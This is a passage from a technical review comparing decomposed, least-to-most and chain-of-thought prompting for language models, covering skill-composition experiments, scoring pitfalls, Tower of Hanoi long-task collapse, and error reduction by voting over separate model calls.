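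With separate prompts, a person or a program can also test each step on its own. If a system keeps picking wrong letters, its developer can rewrite the prompt that picks letters without changing the others, or replace that prompt with a line of code. When one prompt produces every step, any change to it might affect all of them. Naming the skill used at each step, as Skills-in-Context does, makes mistakes easier to find afterwards, but by then the model has already used the wrong result.

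An extra call can raise scores without improving the reasoning. Khot and colleagues left the chain of thought unchanged and used a second call only to read the final answer from it. This raised accuracy from 36% to 50.6% on 300 GSM8K problems and from 78% to 95% on 200 problems from an easier set. The usual scoring program had looked for a number after the words "answer is", but the model often ended its solution in some other way. Researchers comparing one call with several need to score both in the same way, or they may attribute to decomposition a gain that came from formatting.

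### When examples of single skills do harm

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that adding more examples of basic skills to a prompt made models worse at combining them, which is surprising if putting those skills into a prompt helps. They gave 12 open models examples of two simple tasks, a few examples that combined them, and a new problem that needed both.

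In one pair of tasks, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a number sign means "swap the words". "* Dry Lie" gives "Wet Stand", "Sad Less #" gives "Less Sad", and "* Rich Humble #" should give "Proud Poor". The models had to infer what the symbols meant from the examples.

Accuracy rose with more combined examples but usually fell with more simple ones. Llama 13B lost 7.5 points on average as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and they did so more often for an operation when the prompt contained more examples of it. They seem to have treated the simple examples as patterns for the whole answer instead of for parts of it.

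Writing out the intermediate result did not reliably solve this. After correctly turning "Grow Respect" into "Shrink Disrespect", one model applied both operations again when it should only have swapped the words. Liu and colleagues then labeled the steps. A combined example became "Step1: * Rich Humble #, Step2: Poor Proud #, Step3: Proud Poor". An example of opposites alone had steps 1 and 2 filled in and question marks for step 3, to show where that operation belonged in the sequence. The table shows average accuracy for five of the models, with 30 examples of each simple task and two combined examples.

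| Model | Answers only | Intermediate results | Labeled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6% | 45.9% | 47.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.1% | 64.9% | 74.3% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 71.2% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-distilled 8B | 58.2% | 60.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2% | 92.2% | 91.3% |

Labels gave the best score for 10 of the 12 models. The exceptions were Llama 2 7B, which did best with answers only, and Llama 3.3 70B, which did about as well with unlabeled intermediate results. Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5, so the harm may be smaller or absent in those models.

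They also give a mathematical reason why labels could help. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step is one of *H* possible operations, and any two operations give different results on more than a fraction ε of inputs. With examples that show only the final answer, their bound on the number needed to keep the error below ε, with probability 1 − δ, is

(*T* ln *H* + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If the learner sees intermediate results and knows which step each simple example belongs to, it can identify every step with

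(ln *H* + ln(*T*/δ)) / ε

examples, either of the combined task or of each simple one. For 10 steps, 1,000 possible operations, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give about 721 and 122. These are guarantees for an ideal learner and do not predict how many examples a language model needs. But they show why it matters to know where an example belongs, since the learner can then work out each step separately instead of searching through every possible sequence of steps.

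These findings are compatible with Skills-in-Context. Liu and colleagues shuffled their simple examples among the combined ones and wrote them in the same form as the test problem, so a model could easily confuse them. A Skills-in-Context prompt lists the skills in a separate section, names them, and repeats those names where the worked examples use them. In the ablation, removing the repeated names hurt performance most.

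Separate prompts would also prevent this confusion. In Decomposed Prompting, the prompt for swapping two words would contain only examples of swapping, so the model could not mistake them for examples of the whole task. Liu and colleagues did not test this. Separate prompts would probably help models like Llama 2 7B most, which labels did not help, provided the model could do each operation reliably when asked for it alone.

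## Stronger models with and without a written decomposition

Least-to-most prompting beat the alternatives on SCAN with all three models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2022. The common view that stronger models have since closed the gap can mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Ceiling: the model gets almost everything right with any prompt | All prompts score close to 100%, and the gap returns on harder problems |
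| Unprompted decomposition: the model splits problems up on its own | Its answers to a bare question contain subproblems, and accuracy falls when it has to leave them out |
| Interference: prescribed steps get in the way | A prompt with steps scores below the bare question, under the same scoring rules, on a task with room for improvement |

A model that already scores as high as possible on twelve-word lists might still benefit from least-to-most prompting on lists of 500 words. If a model decomposes problems by itself, a written decomposition is redundant but may do no harm. The only reason to avoid one is if it interferes with the model's reasoning.

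### Models that write their own steps

Recent models still need written steps for arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives scores for two small open models with and without them. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85% with steps and 9% when it had to answer immediately, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 90% and 20%. Across 25 tasks, steps added 23 points for Llama and 25 for Qwen, but they lowered both models' scores on a few, such as recommending films. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which draws on more than 100 papers and tests of 14 models, also found that steps help mainly with math and logic.

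Many models now write these steps without an exemplar. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes two answers to a problem about mixing drinks. Someone has 10 liters of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one liter, and adds the rest to 15 liters of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. How much water is in the mixture? One answer came from Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematics, which was given only the problem. In a numbered list, it found 6 liters of water in the remaining orange drink and 9 in the pineapple drink, then added them to get 15. A person writing a least-to-most prompt would probably have chosen the same subproblems.

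Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, began its answer with "16 liters". It then worked out the correct total of 15, but subtracted the spilled liter a second time and eventually returned to 16. Its steps came too late to help. Steps written after the answer had not helped LaMDA in 2022 either.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes a model's successful attempts more likely. The reward depends only on the answer, but attempts with useful steps succeed more often, so training also makes the model more likely to write steps before answering.

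A simplified calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a model writes steps in a share *s* of its attempts and has Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, 90% with steps and 20% without. If training reproduces attempts in proportion to their success, the new share is

0.9*s* / (0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*)).

The share rises from 50% to 82% after one round and 95% after two. Real training changes a model more gradually, but in the same direction. It also makes the model more likely to split a problem or check a result, if the model already does these things sometimes and they help.

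According to *Harnessing Chain-of-Thought Metadata for Task Routing and Adversarial Prompt Detection* (2025), DeepSeek first trained its reasoning model R1 on carefully chosen examples of long written reasoning. Worked examples were therefore still useful, but they came from the developer during training instead of from the user in a prompt. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training was also more effective with a more detailed instruction about how to reason than with a short one.

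According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 typically restates the problem, works through it to a first answer, reconsiders that answer, and then gives a final one. It usually breaks the problem into parts while working toward the first answer, a phase the paper calls "bloom". Qwen3, another reasoning model, follows the same pattern, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasons very differently, so training a model to reason does not always produce the same style. More reasoning is not always better, since correct solutions from all three models tended to be shorter than incorrect ones.

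"Single pass" therefore means something different for these models. In 2022, code-davinci-002 copied the format of its exemplars, which on SCAN broke a command down by only one level. A reasoning model can go down as many levels as the problem requires and correct earlier results, all in one output. This supplies much of what the 2022 chain-of-thought prompt lacked. Because such a model may decompose the problem in both conditions, comparing least-to-most prompting with a single pass now tests a person's choice of subproblems against the model's own, rather than decomposition against no decomposition.

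A single request to an agent can involve many model calls. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness, the code around an agent's model that writes prompts, processes the answers and calls the model again without a person's help. A researcher who wants a true single-pass condition has to check that no such harness is running.

Some researchers still separate planning from solving. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one model to write only subquestions, then gives a second model those subquestions and the original problem. This resembles the two stages of least-to-most prompting, except that training replaces the exemplars.

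### Plain and elaborate prompts on three OpenAI models

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, compared three prompts on GSM8K to see how the best prompt changes as models improve. The first was the question alone. The second also asked the model to reason step by step before stating its answer clearly. The third, which Khan calls Sculpting, asked for steps too, but told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine" that uses only the numbers and relationships in the problem and no common sense.

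| Model | Problems | Question alone | Step by step | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

Khan concludes that the Sculpting rules stop a mid-level model from making unjustified assumptions but make a stronger one too literal. In one problem, Suzy's iPhone is 1 year old and Ben's is "two times older". With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 took this to mean 2 years old, the intended meaning. Under the Sculpting rules, it added 2 years to the age of Suzy's phone and got 3.

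The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is weak. Sculpting leads by only four problems on GPT-4o, and even if it solved every problem that the step-by-step prompt solved, a four-to-none split has a one-in-eight probability by chance. One of the problems that Khan uses to explain the lead is faulty. Its sequence is 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, and its stated rule is that each term equals the previous term plus the new term's position, which would make the second term 4. The step-by-step prompt's answer, 17, continues the sequence as printed, but Khan counts it as wrong because the stated rule gives 18.

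The full GPT-5 run is more convincing. The model solved 1,269 problems with the step-by-step prompt and 1,238 with Sculpting, a difference of 31. It made 48 errors with the first prompt and 79 with the second, so the two runs can have disagreed on at most 127 problems. Since 31/√127 is about 2.75, well above the usual threshold of 1.96, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear which model produced these scores, because Khan calls it gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01, and that date is about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

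Even this result supports interference only in a narrow sense. Sculpting did no worse than the question alone, so its extra rules seem only to have canceled the benefit of asking for steps. Asking for steps without those rules helped GPT-5, though part of that gain may come from the request to state the answer clearly. When a response had no marked answer, Khan's scoring program took the last number, which could be wrong if the model added a remark after its answer. None of the prompts supplied subquestions, so the study does not test least-to-most prompting.

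### Worked solutions that lower the score

Pushkin and colleagues tested more directly whether exemplars hurt performance. They gave three models between 1 and 16 randomly chosen GSM8K exemplars and averaged the scores over ten runs. Some exemplars used the dataset's human-written solutions. Others used the model's own solutions to the training problems, kept only if the final answer was right. The table shows the best score for each kind of prompt.

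| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step", no exemplars | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Exemplars written by people | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| The model's own step-by-step solutions | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.4% |

Mathstral lost almost 10 points when it had human-written solutions to imitate, the clearest case of interference in either study. Its own solutions did not have this effect, so the loss probably came from having to match someone else's style and format rather than from the presence of worked steps. Pushkin and colleagues give the same explanation.

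Human-written exemplars harmed Qwen less than the paper claims. The text gives Qwen's highest score with them as 83.4%, five points below its score when given only the problem, but the results include a score of 87.6%, only one point below. Llama, which often answered before reasoning, gained 13 points from the same kind of exemplars. It gained slightly more from the phrase "Let's think step by step", so it seems to have needed an instruction to reason more than a demonstration of how.

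The scoring method could easily have produced a false result. With one human-written exemplar, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's format, but 86.9% when Pushkin and colleagues used another prompt to extract the final answer from the same solutions. Adding exemplars raised accuracy under the first method to 81.1%, mostly because the model learned where to put its answer rather than because its reasoning improved.

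These findings agree with those of Cheng and colleagues, who also found that strong models gained little from exemplars once the scoring was correct. But all three models in the newer study date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it does not show whether the same is true of frontier models. It does show how much baseline performance has improved. Qwen2.5-7B scored 88.6% on GSM8K when given only the problem, whereas code-davinci-002 reached 68% with Zhou and colleagues' best least-to-most prompt.

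### Tasks with more room for improvement

Tasks harder than GSM8K provide a better test of whether prompting still matters. *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026) tested 16 models on quantum programming exercises. Five exemplars gave the best average score, 57.8%, followed by a single exemplar at 56.7%, chain-of-thought prompting at 56.3% and a plain request at 55.4%. More than 40% of the exercises remained unsolved, so the small differences were not due to a ceiling. A plain request with more detailed instructions did worst, at 50.8%. Chain-of-thought prompting also narrowed the range of scores. Compared with the plain request, it raised the lowest score from 24.9% to 31.4% and reduced the highest from 83.1% to 79.7%. This would fit the idea that written guidance helps weaker models and hinders stronger ones, though two extremes out of 16 are weak evidence.

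Dividing the work into stages can still help a strong model. *ClickSight* (2026) had GPT-5 interpret records of students' clicks in two learning simulations. In a chemistry simulation, a chain of prompts scored significantly higher overall than a plain request or a single chain-of-thought prompt. In a pharmacy simulation, no method was significantly better than another. These results may not carry over to math problems, because the task asks for interpretation instead of calculation.

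Badly designed stages can greatly reduce accuracy. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) split the solving of math problems into a fixed series of model calls, the first of which listed the quantities and the question. In one version, each later call received only the previous call's output, while in the other it also received the original problem. The table gives accuracy on 200 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition math.

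| Model | One chain-of-thought call | Four calls, problem always shown | Four calls, previous output only |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 79.5% | 55.5% | 15.0% |
| gemma-4-12B | 86.5% | 82.0% | 45.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 78.0% | 55.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 71.0% | 65.5% | 55.5% |

Most of the loss came from hiding the original problem from the later calls. A list of quantities leaves out how they are related, and telling the model to keep "every relationship stated between them" reduced the loss in all nine models tested this way. In another test, on harder versions of GSM8K problems, the researchers added back the original text with nearly all its words replaced by blanks, which kept its length. This recovered none of the loss, so the later calls needed the content and not just a longer prompt.

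Least-to-most prompting avoids much of this loss because, as Bu and colleagues point out, it carries every earlier answer forward. This makes the middle column the closer comparison. The three newer models scored 3.5 to 5.5 points lower there than in a single call, a difference of 7 to 11 problems, which could be chance for any one model. Four calls gave these models no advantage, even with the full problem included. However, the stages were the same for every problem, whereas least-to-most prompting lets the model choose subquestions to suit each one.

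A correct plan can also fail because the model lacks a fact that the plan requires. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) gave models decompositions known to be correct. In some cases, the model answered the original question correctly when asked directly but got it wrong when following the plan, because it could not find the intermediate facts. The paper suggests that the direct answer had relied on a shortcut. In other cases, the model knew the facts but invented an answer when asked directly, and following the plan through those facts in order corrected it. A decomposition can therefore help or hurt the same model, depending on what it knows about each part.

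### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare least-to-most and chain-of-thought prompting on SCAN, the last-letter task or GSM8K with models from 2025 or 2026, so the claim that stronger models have closed the gap on these tasks rests on indirect evidence. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) still cites the 2022 scores for least-to-most prompting. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) includes the last-letter task, but only with four-word lists, four open models from 2024, and standard and chain-of-thought prompts. The closest test is probably by Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, who compared least-to-most and chain-of-thought prompting with Llama 3 70B on a variant of the last-letter task.

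A useful rerun would need tasks hard enough to keep scores from bunching near 100%. In the last-letter task, a researcher can lengthen the lists until the model answers the bare question correctly only about half the time. SCAN is less suitable because its grammar allows at most 48 actions. The test should include the bare question, a chain-of-thought prompt that builds up the answer gradually, and least-to-most prompting in both one call and several. Comparing the bare question with the gradual chain would show whether the model still needs a demonstration. Comparing one call with several would show whether separate calls still help.

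### What an average near the ceiling can hide

When scores are high, a small gain can remove a large share of the remaining errors. Khan's step-by-step prompt raised GPT-5's score by 2.4 points over the question alone, but it cut errors from 79 to 48, or by 39%. An average score also doesn't show which problems a model gets wrong. In 2022, the whole gain from least-to-most prompting in the one-exemplar GSM8K test came from problems with five or more steps. If a newer model solves all the short problems and most of the long ones, its total score may hardly change when a prompt helps with the rest.

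A high score may also depend on the problems being familiar. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) rewrote GSM8K problems with different stories but the same numbers and answers. A plague infecting people, for example, might become a rumor spreading. All 14 models or settings tested did worse. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 lost less than 0.1 points when only the wording changed, 2.6 when the story changed, and 7.6 when the story changed in problems that already had new names and numbers. The general pattern was the same whether the prompt included eight worked examples or none.

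Part of this decline comes from how the researchers selected the problems. They tried each rewritten problem on three other models, kept the problems on which the models disagreed, and discarded many that all three solved or all three failed. This probably left a harder set than the original, so the decline does not measure memorization alone. It still shows that a score near 95% on GSM8K does not guarantee the same accuracy on similar arithmetic.

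An average score also doesn't show whether a model that scores 97% always fails on the same 3% of questions or fails on any question 3% of the time. To distinguish the two, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models the same easy questions repeatedly. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. One question, similar to the last-letter task but visual, shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word, in order.

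The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related questions, their scores fell to an average of 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success in several attempts was enough, they succeeded on every group of related questions, so their failures were mostly intermittent and on tasks they could do.

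Compounding errors could explain a drop of this size. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will give four correct answers in a row only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The same compounding lowered accuracy on long word lists in 2022.

Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts, so the exam does not measure how often models fail in everyday use. Models have also improved since then, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress in the six months before the November 2026 launch.

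The gap is also likely to be smaller on text-only tasks like SCAN, since 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. More reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text and symbols. If a model misreads a letter's color, reasoning more about the order of the letters will not correct it. Asking about one word at a time might help the model look more carefully, but the exam measures how consistently models answer and does not compare prompting methods.

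## The Tower of Hanoi and very long tasks

The Tower of Hanoi is a useful test for models that have mastered short problems, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed while the rules stay the same. The puzzle has three pegs, one of which holds a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

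The standard solution is recursive. To move *n* disks, move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2^*n* − 1.

Three disks take 7 moves, 10 disks take 1,023, and 20 disks take 1,048,575.

A solver can also use a rule to find one move at a time. Every other move shifts the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed direction, going from the last peg back to the first. Each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't move the smallest disk. Someone following this rule needs to know only the current position and the previous move.

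The recursive solution has the same structure as least-to-most prompting, since a model could solve towers of one disk, two disks and so on, using each answer twice in the next. However, the last answer would still have to list every move. Dividing the puzzle into single moves instead keeps every answer short.

If errors are independent, they compound as they did in the last-letter task. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model has about a 37% chance of making 1,000 correct moves in a row (0.999^1000).

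| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73.2% | 96.9% |
| 7 | 127 | 27.9% | 88.1% |
| 8 | 255 | 7.7% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | below 0.01% | 35.9% |
| 12 | 4,095 | below 0.01% | 1.7% |

### The collapse at about eight disks

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, used this puzzle and three others to test how reasoning models handle longer problems. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from R1, and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and counted a solution as correct if every move was legal and the stack ended up on the right peg.

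Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 still solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts, but its accuracy fell to about zero with nine disks. The models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

However, a model's score can collapse without a sudden loss of ability. R1's score of 18.2% on eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, implies that it got about 99.3% of moves right. At the same rate, it would solve only about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, which take 511 moves, so it could easily fail all 25 attempts.

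Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first mistake in a ten-disk solution typically came at around move 100, long before the end. A constant error rate of 1% per move would be expected to produce the same result. But a constant rate does not explain why Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks even though it got past move 100 with ten. Its accuracy per move may have been lower on the larger puzzle.

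To check whether random sampling caused the failures, they had R1 always choose its most likely next token. It then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so sampling is unlikely to be the main cause. Accumulating errors could still be the cause, because the most likely token can also be wrong.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) provides more direct evidence that errors accumulate. It asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk solution and varied the number of moves. It shuffled the disk labels so that models could not recite a memorized answer. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, but the curve fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors build up.

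Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models pseudocode for the recursive solution. Accuracy did not improve and still collapsed at about the same point. The researchers found this surprising because following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one. If the models could already produce this well-known solution, though, the pseudocode added nothing, and they struggled to carry it out.

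The researchers tried to rule out prior knowledge by using a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers have to swap sides. Supplying an algorithm did not help there either. But the algorithm was a search that tries possible moves and backtracks when it reaches a dead end. The model still had to find the solution, so this did not test whether it could follow known steps.

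### Output limits and programs

In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the models were hitting limits on answer length. Some models wrote that they would stop to avoid making the list of moves too long. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk solution but not for the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one.

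This objection applies to the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. It does not explain failures at eight or nine disks. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that models stopped early because they misjudged how many tokens they had left. That could explain an incomplete list of moves but not an illegal move 40 or 50 moves into a 255-move solution. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports that none of its single-pass answers reached a 30,000-token limit.

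Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although there were too few trials to estimate their accuracy precisely. This is good evidence that the models could state the procedure, so their failures on long lists of moves do not show that they lacked a general solution. The test does not show whether they could carry out hundreds of moves themselves. The program is also standard textbook material, so a model could have memorized it.

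Another of Lawsen's criticisms, that the original River Crossing test included impossible cases, was clearly right. Puzzles with six or more pairs of people can't be solved with a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases, but noted that the models had already started failing with three pairs, which take only 11 moves.

Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks when asked for only a few moves at a time, which suggests that long answers were not the main problem. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the model ten times at each size from three to ten disks. Each call gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they had trouble with as few as four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without reaching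 the goal.

Separate calls were therefore not enough in this experiment. One possible reason is that the model had to plan each call from an unfamiliar position partway through a solution, which is hard without a rule for choosing the next move.

### A million moves, one call at a time

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, supplied such a rule and made a separate call for every move. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, on a puzzle with 20 disks. For each move, their system, called MAKER, did the following:

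1. A script sent the model the rules of the puzzle, the rule for finding one move at a time, the previous move and the current position.
2. The model returned the next move and the position after it.
3. The script discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The script kept asking until one answer had three more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next step.

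The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Because every move needed at least three answers, this took more than three million calls. Meyerson and colleagues had first sampled single moves to estimate the cost of using various models. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer mistakes than gpt-4.1-mini but cost more, and they estimated that gpt-4.1-mini saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial options. An open model, gpt-oss-20B, would have been cheaper still, but they found its hosting service less reliable.

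The short context was possible because the position contains everything a solver needs to know about the earlier moves. With least-to-most prompting, the last prompt would have contained about a million earlier moves. The short context also seems to have kept accuracy stable, since the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks increased.

People supplied both the division into single moves and the strategy, so the model had no planning to do. The hand-written decompositions for GSM8K also left the model much less to work out. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, whose lab led the work, describes the system as carrying out a known plan. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle instantly, but they chose it to test reliability over many steps.

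In a smaller experiment, they had gpt-4.1-mini propose ways to split a multiplication problem, vote on them, solve the parts and combine the results. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is better evidence that a model can find a decomposition itself, although multiplication also has well-known procedures.

The million-move experiment used a different model from Shojaee and colleagues' experiment, along with a simpler rule and repeated answers, and it had the model write out the position after every move. Any of these differences could have improved accuracy, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of separate calls.

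### How voting reduces errors

Separate calls could not have completed the puzzle without voting, because short answers from gpt-4.1-mini were wrong about once in 1,000 moves. At that rate, there would be about 1,000 mistakes over the whole solution.

Suppose that each answer is right with probability *p*, that there is only one competing wrong answer, and that votes are independent. The script stops when one answer leads by *k* votes. For every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, there is a mirror-image sequence in which the wrong one does. The winning side has *k* more votes, so the first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second. The probability that the right answer wins is therefore

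1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls from one in 1,000 to about one in a billion. The next table gives the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves.

| Accuracy of a single answer | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | almost 0 | 35.0% | 99.9% | above 99.9% |
| 99% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 33.9% | 98.9% |

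Even at 90% accuracy, a lead of eight votes would give about a 98% chance of success. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move.

Meyerson and colleagues argue for splitting a task as finely as possible because long answers rarely match exactly, which makes voting expensive. In their formula, putting *m* moves in each call multiplies the cost by 1/*p*^(*m* − 1), where *p* is the accuracy per move. At 99.9% accuracy, however, 100 moves per call would raise the cost by only about 10%, while 10,000 would multiply it by about 22,000. If accuracy per move stays the same in longer answers, as the formula assumes, there is little reason to limit each call to one move.

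### Mistakes that several answers share

Voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any particular wrong one at every step. If a model misread one position 60% of the time and always made the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes would reduce its chance of a correct move from 40% to about 23%. A single step like this could ruin a million-step solution, even if every other step were almost certain to succeed.

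Meyerson and colleagues found signs that the model's errors were correlated. If the errors had been independent, the first two answers would both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole puzzle. The number was much higher when the researchers allowed long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and discarding such answers reduced it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had misread the position and then reasoned in circles.

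The move at step 10,241 needed 18 votes. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg. Some answers instead treated disk 14, at the bottom of that peg, as if it were on top, and moved disk 13 onto it. These answers gave the same wrong move but recorded the new position in two ways, so the script counted them as separate candidates.

That split seems to have helped the right answer win. If only these three candidates received votes, a lead of three over each rival means the right answer had 8 to 10 of the 18 votes. If the script had compared only the moves, the right one would have led by at most two votes, and voting would have continued. The script checked that every disk appeared once in the new position, but it didn't check that the move was legal. A legality check would have ruled out this mistake.

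The example also shows why it helps to record the position as well as the move. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the optimal strategy for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and has them write both, so that researchers can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or made a mistake in updating the board.

Independent calls cannot remove every shared error, because the same model may misread the same prompt each time. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models.

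### Many steps in one context

Whether a long task needs many separate calls depends partly on how a model's accuracy changes within a single context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues measured this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) with a task that requires almost no planning. The model received a dictionary that gave each word a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, it got a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

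All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones from the same family, although the task required no extra knowledge.

Small improvements in accuracy per step can make a large difference to the length of task a model can complete. If accuracy stays constant, the number of steps a model can complete with probability *s* is

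*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model therefore has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. In practice, accuracy fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues judged each update against the model's own previous total, so an earlier wrong total did not automatically make later updates count as wrong.

They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect on turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning a model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Larger models handled a long history better but still showed this effect.

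With thinking switched on, earlier mistakes no longer lowered the Qwen3 models' accuracy, which stayed stable on turn 100 even when every previous answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they may have worked out each turn from scratch.

Gemma 3 12B, a model without reasoning, also became more accurate as the researchers showed it fewer earlier turns. This suggests that the growing history in least-to-most prompts is a disadvantage on long tasks. But a script can safely drop the history only when the latest result contains everything the next step needs, as a running total or a Hanoi position does.

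Voting helped Gemma 3 12B only slightly, and less than written reasoning did, even with a similar number of tokens. This is compatible with the million-move result because the conditions were different. Gemma's votes on each turn were direct answers that all followed the same history, so they could easily share mistakes. In the million-move run, gpt-4.1-mini was given only one position for each move and wrote out its reasoning.

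Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and looked for the largest number of words they could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the models could handle more than six. The table shows results for four frontier models with reasoning, along with the error rates those results would imply if every step were equally reliable.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
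|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The best single pass was therefore much longer than the Hanoi solutions on which reasoning models had collapsed a few months earlier. The tasks are not equivalent, because a model can add numbers in any order, whereas each Hanoi move depends on the position left by the previous one. The models also date from 2025. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the puzzle tests to nine tasks and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and still reports limits as puzzles grow.

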